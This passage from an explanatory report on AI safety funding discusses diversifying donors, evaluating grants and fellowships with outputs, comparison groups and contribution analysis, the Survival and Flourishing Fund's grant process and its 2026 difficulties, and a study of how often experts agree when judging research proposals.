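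Leicht therefore wants many separate groups with different politics. A conservative presidential candidate might listen to a donor worried about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist would avoid anyone connected to an AI company. Donors also disagree about policy. Some want companies to keep their best models in-house, while others think public release is the only way to learn how to make them safe. With few groups to choose from, many donors would have to fund a policy they only half support.

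He also thinks extra money soon achieves less within any one group. Finding a message that makes a politician care about AI safety costs relatively little, while winning that politician a contested election costs far more. Funders should therefore find such messages for every political camp before paying for expensive races.

Supporters of one coordinated effort argue that political power comes from concentration. Leicht says they expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and think no Democrat can win against labour unions and child-safety groups. If so, safety donors should join that coalition and put everything behind its strategy. A dozen small groups could contradict each other, and a new group needs time and experienced staff before anyone in Washington trusts it. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks its supporters overrate what more money can buy in hard-fought contests.

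Evidence from other fields partly supports Leicht. Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources for and against a policy change tended to rise together, though this doesn't show that spreading the money would provoke less opposition. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is evidence for both views. Groups with very different politics all worked towards that vote, so separate organisations can apparently coordinate on a narrow goal without sharing a leader or a wider programme.

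Separate names won't be enough if the groups share donors. Humans First campaigns for AI safety among conservatives, which is the kind of variety Leicht wants. In May 2026 a Washington Examiner headline traced its origins to effective altruists, and Sacks dismissed the group as a power play by the effective altruism movement.

If ten groups each have a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing their reputation in a scandal, two will lose it on average, however they are funded. The chance that all ten lose it is about one in ten million if their donors are independent, but 20 percent if they depend on one donor whose disgrace would ruin them all. Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees could become many of those funders, but they own shares in the same company and often know the same people, so opponents may well treat them as one donor.

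## Evaluations: how funders estimate influence before and after a grant

Anthropic's employees may soon have to choose among hundreds of groups seeking their money, and existing funders face the same choice whenever a grant runs out. Campos and Schiff write that governments and foundations increasingly require trials and cost-effectiveness studies in fields such as health, education and welfare. Research and advocacy on AI safety rarely produce that kind of evidence.

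*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed their law in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions campaigned for more than a decade and had a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, a single agreed policy and the backing of large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. A funder that judged the campaigns by their results could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusions about both.

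### Counting outputs

The easiest method is to count what a grantee has produced. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, reports 30 organisations launched, $500 million in follow-on funding and 200 career transitions supported. According to Manifund, which relays those figures, the 50 people who have been through BlueDot's five-day incubator have raised more than $10 million from outside sources.

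Follow-on funding seems to be the best of these measures because another funder has to judge the project worth paying for, but that judgment may not be independent, since AI safety has few large funders. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot introduces some of its grantees to Coefficient. If Coefficient then funds one of them, the new grant partly reflects the opinion of the same funder that supported BlueDot.

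Funders also count milestones, such as a bill's cosponsors or a victory in one state. Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and can exhaust the campaigners who might have pushed for more. An early win can also alert opponents. Some counts make good work look bad. Two progressive organisations that Teles and Schmitt describe trained young writers and activists and regularly lost them to more prominent employers. These departures were a success for the wider movement but would look like a staffing problem in an annual report.

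### Founders Pledge on Horizon

Founders Pledge recommended the Horizon Institute as one of the best options for donors who want more technical talent in public service. By then, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. Founders Pledge reported that Horizon had found a post for every fellow, and that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in "policy and public service roles".

Both figures are less impressive than they look. A candidate who found no host might never have been counted as a fellow. "Policy and public service" is also broader than government and could include a job at a think tank. The 50 included people still in their placements, so fewer than 50 had finished. If, for example, 30 had finished and each had a 90 percent chance of staying, all 30 would stay about one time in 24.

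Founders Pledge interviewed several Horizon fellows, and all of them said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. These interviews are Founders Pledge's only evidence about what the fellows would have done otherwise. The fellows owed their jobs to Horizon, and they may not know what they would have done without it. Founders Pledge accepts that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

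A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that missing answer. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 90 stay in policy. Suppose a tenth of the people the fellowship added to the field later handle a relevant decision, and each of them raises the chance of a good result by 5 percentage points.

| | If 60 would have been in policy anyway | If 80 would have been in policy anyway |
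|---|---|---|
| In policy after the fellowship | 90 | 90 |
| Additional people | 30 | 10 |
| Additional people handling a relevant decision | 3 | 1 |
| Expected decisions changed | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If all 100 stayed and 60 would have been there anyway, the yield would rise only from 0.15 to 0.2. The number who would have been there anyway matters more, and nobody has measured it. An ordinary Horizon fellow can cost up to $153,000 in the first year, or $15.3 million for 100 fellows. At that price, one changed decision would cost about $100 million in the first column and $300 million in the second. Either price could be well worth paying for a decision that prevented a catastrophe, but not for one that changed a reporting deadline.

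The calculation leaves out some benefits and drawbacks. A fellowship might make the other 60 better at their jobs, or get them into those jobs two years earlier. But some of the 30 additional people may have taken posts that equally good candidates would have filled, and some may have left useful work at a safety laboratory.

Donors also need to ask what would have happened without their money. Founders Pledge says more funding could increase Horizon's impact "without necessarily displacing other funders". If Good Ventures, Horizon's largest known funder, would have provided the same money anyway, a new donor is in effect funding whatever Good Ventures does with the money it saves.

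### Outcomes of training programmes

Programmes that train AI safety researchers face the same question about what their students would have done without the training. Manifund gives no comparison group for Halcyon's 200 career transitions or for the money BlueDot's participants raised. Some of those people were presumably about to change careers or start an organisation when they applied.

The results of alumni surveys also depend on who answers. If a programme has 200 alumni, 100 reply, and 80 of those work in AI safety, it could truthfully advertise that 80 percent of respondents work in the field, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. That share is probably below 80 percent, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply. Looking up the missing alumni's jobs online would take little effort and narrow the range.

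Rejected applicants could provide a comparison group. MATS, a research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an optional exercise in which applicants assessed an imaginary research project. About 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who had reached the third stage of selection for its empirical research streams took it. A programme can use scores like these to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be very similar at the start, so a large difference three years later would be good evidence that the programme mattered. If many rejected applicants joined other fellowships, though, the comparison would show only how much better MATS was than those fellowships.

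### Asking insiders who mattered

An evaluator can also ask whose advice people close to a decision used. Teles and Schmitt consider a group's reputation among its peers and policymakers probably the most important thing to know about it, and the hardest to find out. Groups judge their competitors for money too harshly and their friends too kindly, and all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own role. People may also admit failures only to someone they have known for years, which rules out most consultants. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who knows which informants to doubt, and they want foundations to keep such people on staff long term.

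Giving a grantee too much credit out of kindness is probably the more common error in AI safety, because funders, grantees and company employees often know one another socially. An evaluator can reduce this error by asking officials open questions, such as who helped them with a particular clause, without naming the grantee. A group that several offices mention unprompted has a much stronger claim to influence than one they praise when asked about it. Opponents are also worth interviewing because they have no wish to flatter a safety group, though they may exaggerate its power.

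### Testing the claimed path

Contribution analysis starts from a claim that a grant led to a decision. The evaluator writes down each claimed step from the grant to the decision, lists other possible causes, and looks for evidence that fits one explanation but not the others.

RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a good case for testing a claim of influence. The claim is that Open Philanthropy's money paid for RAND staff, whose analysis officials then used in the order. Two rival explanations are that the officials had already decided what they wanted, or that a different adviser supplied the same ideas. The recording of RAND's internal meeting is evidence that RAND was involved, but it is consistent with all three explanations. Dated drafts would be more useful. If the computing threshold for reporting appeared in a RAND memo before it appeared in any government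 document, the claim would become much stronger. If it appeared in a government draft first, RAND could at most have improved that clause.

Whoever does the analysis also chooses the rival explanations, and a funder who likes the grant may pick weak ones. Someone who doubts the grant should choose the explanations instead. The funder should also analyse some grants chosen at random, so that it doesn't study only its successes.

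Even correct findings can mislead when funders add them up. Teles and Schmitt point out that health care reform drew on academic research into costs and on political organising that had little to do with health. Suppose three groups, each backed by a different funder, were all essential to passing one law. Each funder could correctly report that the law would have failed without its grant, but adding up their reports would count the same law three times.

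### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt's most radical suggestion is that funders evaluate organisations instead of their individual campaigns. A good group can lose for reasons outside its control, and a tactic that won last time may already have stopped working. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, was effective until everyone did it. They therefore look for what they call strategic capacity, which includes noticing political shifts, changing tactics in response and attracting talented people. They admire the staff of some conservative foundations, who read what their grantees wrote instead of asking them for reports and statistics.

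This method suits AI policy, where a plan written in January may be useless by June. But outsiders can hardly check it, so a programme officer can mistake confidence for ability, or prefer people with similar opinions, without anyone being able to prove it. Teles and Schmitt say the conservative foundations' approach has been "vindicated many times over", but they chose foundations that had become famous for succeeding. Other foundations may have trusted their own judgement just as much, backed the wrong people and been forgotten.

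*Assessing Advocacy*, published later in the same journal, Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a more structured alternative. Its framework scores a project on nine conditions before a funder commits money, including whether the project has effective champions and good timing. The framework is meant to support expert judgement, not replace it. Its main advantage may be that it gives the funder a written score to compare later with what happened.

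### Rare successes and when to stop

Many AI safety funders expect most of their grants to achieve little and hope that a few will achieve a great deal. People in effective altruism call this hits-based giving. Teles and Schmitt recommend a similar approach called spread betting, in which a funder supports many different organisations and strategies and judges them as a whole over as long a period as possible. On this view, turning down an odd project that would have worked is as bad a mistake as funding one that fails.

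A good funder and a bad one can look the same for years. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, each with a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $40 million. On average, the results are worth twice what the funder spends, but there is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 grants fail. If each grant had only a 1 percent chance, the results would be worth less than the funder spends on average, and all 20 would fail 82 percent of the time.

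Someone who first thought the two kinds of funder equally likely should, after 20 failures, put the chance that this is the bad kind at about 70 percent. It would take 72 failures in a row to reach 95 percent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants in 2025 alone, but it may wait a decade to learn how they turned out.

It is just as hard to decide when to give up on a single grantee, because every failing organisation can say that it will succeed later. Teles and Schmitt stress that causes can go nowhere for decades and then succeed suddenly. Congress repealed the ban on openly gay soldiers in 2010 after years of quiet persuasion and litigation, and donors who had left early would have missed it.

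Before making a grant, a funder can set the conditions that would change its mind about the grantee. Results are too rare to be much help, so the conditions should be things the funder can observe within a year or two, such as whether officials still call the group for advice and whether its best people have stayed. If a grantee fails most of them, the funder should need a strong reason to renew, not just that politics is unpredictable.

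### Several evaluators, one budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with uncertainty by asking several people to choose grants separately. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators worked in three tracks, with six in the main track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks. Each evaluator estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already had. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, made similar estimates of the value of following each evaluator's advice. Software turned these estimates into grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

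For example, suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The evaluator rates the first step at group A at 10 points, the second at 6 and the third at 2. At group B, the first step rates 8 points and the second 3. The three highest-rated steps are A's first, B's first and A's second, so A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000, without the evaluator having to name a grant size.

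The results differed greatly between tracks. The last column below shows results for a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates. SecureDNA works on biosecurity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the first groups to study extinction risk from AI, and FAR AI is a safety research nonprofit.

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average |
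|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |

The evaluators disagreed less than the sums suggest, because Tallinn gave some of them more money to allocate than others. An evaluator may also have given a group little because someone else was already giving it enough. Still, a committee that had to agree on every grant might have rejected some applicants that one track strongly supported, so the procedure suits a funder looking for rare successes.

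Letting individual evaluators follow their enthusiasms also makes it easier for a bad project to get through. If each of twelve evaluators independently had a 10 percent chance of badly overrating a harmful project, there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one of them did. A funder that does this needs some way to stop the worst mistakes.

### What went wrong in 2026

The organisers, Survival and Flourishing Corp, can refuse to handle a grant that they think would do more harm than good. In 2026 they asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the organisers at first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. They later said its opinions were only advice, and blamed internal confusion. According to Manifund, the organisers' chief executive, Ethan Ashkie,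 acknowledged that there had been delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that the organisers had not gone ahead with some of the grants evaluators had recommended.

The panel has the weakness that Teles and Schmitt describe in peer reviews. Its members work in the same field as the applicants and may compete with them for money. Three of the four members who agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received recommendations worth about $2 million in total in the Fund's 2025 round. The organisers tell evaluators how many members liked or disliked a proposal, but not which members. That lets members speak freely, but it prevents an evaluator from discounting a rival's objection.

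An evaluator in the 2026 round published a complaint on the forum LessWrong, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The organisers had estimated 30 hours of work, including an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The evaluator probably read none in full, and says colleagues often relied on AI summaries. One experienced colleague first entered estimates implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, but changed them after the evaluator objected. Someone else from the round, possibly that colleague, thought the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the complaint as a whole.

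The organisers replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals. If evaluators spent the other 29 hours on those, each proposal would get about 35 minutes, with no time left for meetings. The organisers also corrected several details and said that a faster process had approved more than $8 million in April and May. Although the evaluator was trying to persuade readers that the system was bad, they still guessed that the Fund's grants were probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

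The complaint raises a bigger problem: nobody at the Fund is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, which makes it harder to learn from past grants. Most of the evaluators were new to the job, so even if a mistake was well documented, the next evaluator might not hear about it and could repeat it.

The Fund recommended $63.1 million in 2026, far above its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The Freedom track accounted for $31.2 million, compared with an expected $2 million to $4 million. Applicants and evaluators could hardly have planned for that. Good applications might explain the larger total, but so could the arrival of a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz.

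Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that grew partly out of work with the Fund's organisers, offers donors "evaluators with strong track records". Unless someone checks how those evaluators' earlier choices turned out, the phrase will mean only that they have experience or a good reputation.

### How well do experts judge projects?

Anthropic's August 2026 study *TASTE* gives some idea of how much funders can expect from expert judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals that an AI model had written based on real ones. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and could change their scores.

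Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those outside their pair 49 percent of the time, so discussion alone did not help. This agreement reached 68 percent only when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

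The study's main estimate is 77 percent agreement between experts. It applies to 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so it describes fairly clear choices. For two decent proposals in the same area, 53 percent is probably a better estimate of agreement.

Experts who often disagree may still pick the better proposal more often than chance. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 53 percent then implies that each is right about 62 percent of the time, and a rate of 77 percent implies about 87 percent. If five researchers are each right 62 percent of the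 time, their majority vote would be right about 72 percent of the time. Using several evaluators therefore helps, but only if they make different mistakes. Five people who share a wrong assumption will agree and still choose badly. We can't tell from the study how often that happened, because nobody carried out the proposals.

Some disagreements were easy to fix because one researcher had misread the proposal (17 percent) or did not know about earlier work (9 percent). Others were more fundamental because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how future AI systems would behave (23 percent), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21 percent). Careful reading would reduce the simple errors, which is a reason to worry when evaluators have 20 seconds for a first look.

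Funders may do better than these researchers. They know who will do the work, and many of the applications they receive are plainly weak, whereas Baig and colleagues had filtered out the worst proposals. But funders can't yet rely on AI to make these judgments. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and the others did no better than chance.

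### Questions to ask

A donor without an evaluation team can still ask the questions below. Answering most of them takes only a few interviews and some records that the grantee or funder should already have.

| What the donor is assessing | Question | Method it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A grant | What did the funder expect, in writing, and what would have made it stop? | Hits-based giving with conditions set in advance |
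| A grant | What else could have caused the result, and what evidence counts against those causes? | Contribution analysis |
| A grant | Do officials mention the group before anyone names it? | Asking insiders |
| A grant | When did the group last drop a tactic that had stopped working? | Judging the advocate |
| A grant | Did several people score the proposal separately, and why did they disagree? | Using several evaluators |
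| A placement | Where are the applicants who narrowly missed out? | Counting outputs, with a comparison group |
| A placement | Which decision did the person work on, and who would have done it otherwise? | Contribution analysis |
| A forecaster | How many dated forecasts has the person made in total, including the bad ones? | Counting outputs, with the failures included |
| A forecaster | Who changed a written plan after seeing a forecast? | Contribution analysis |
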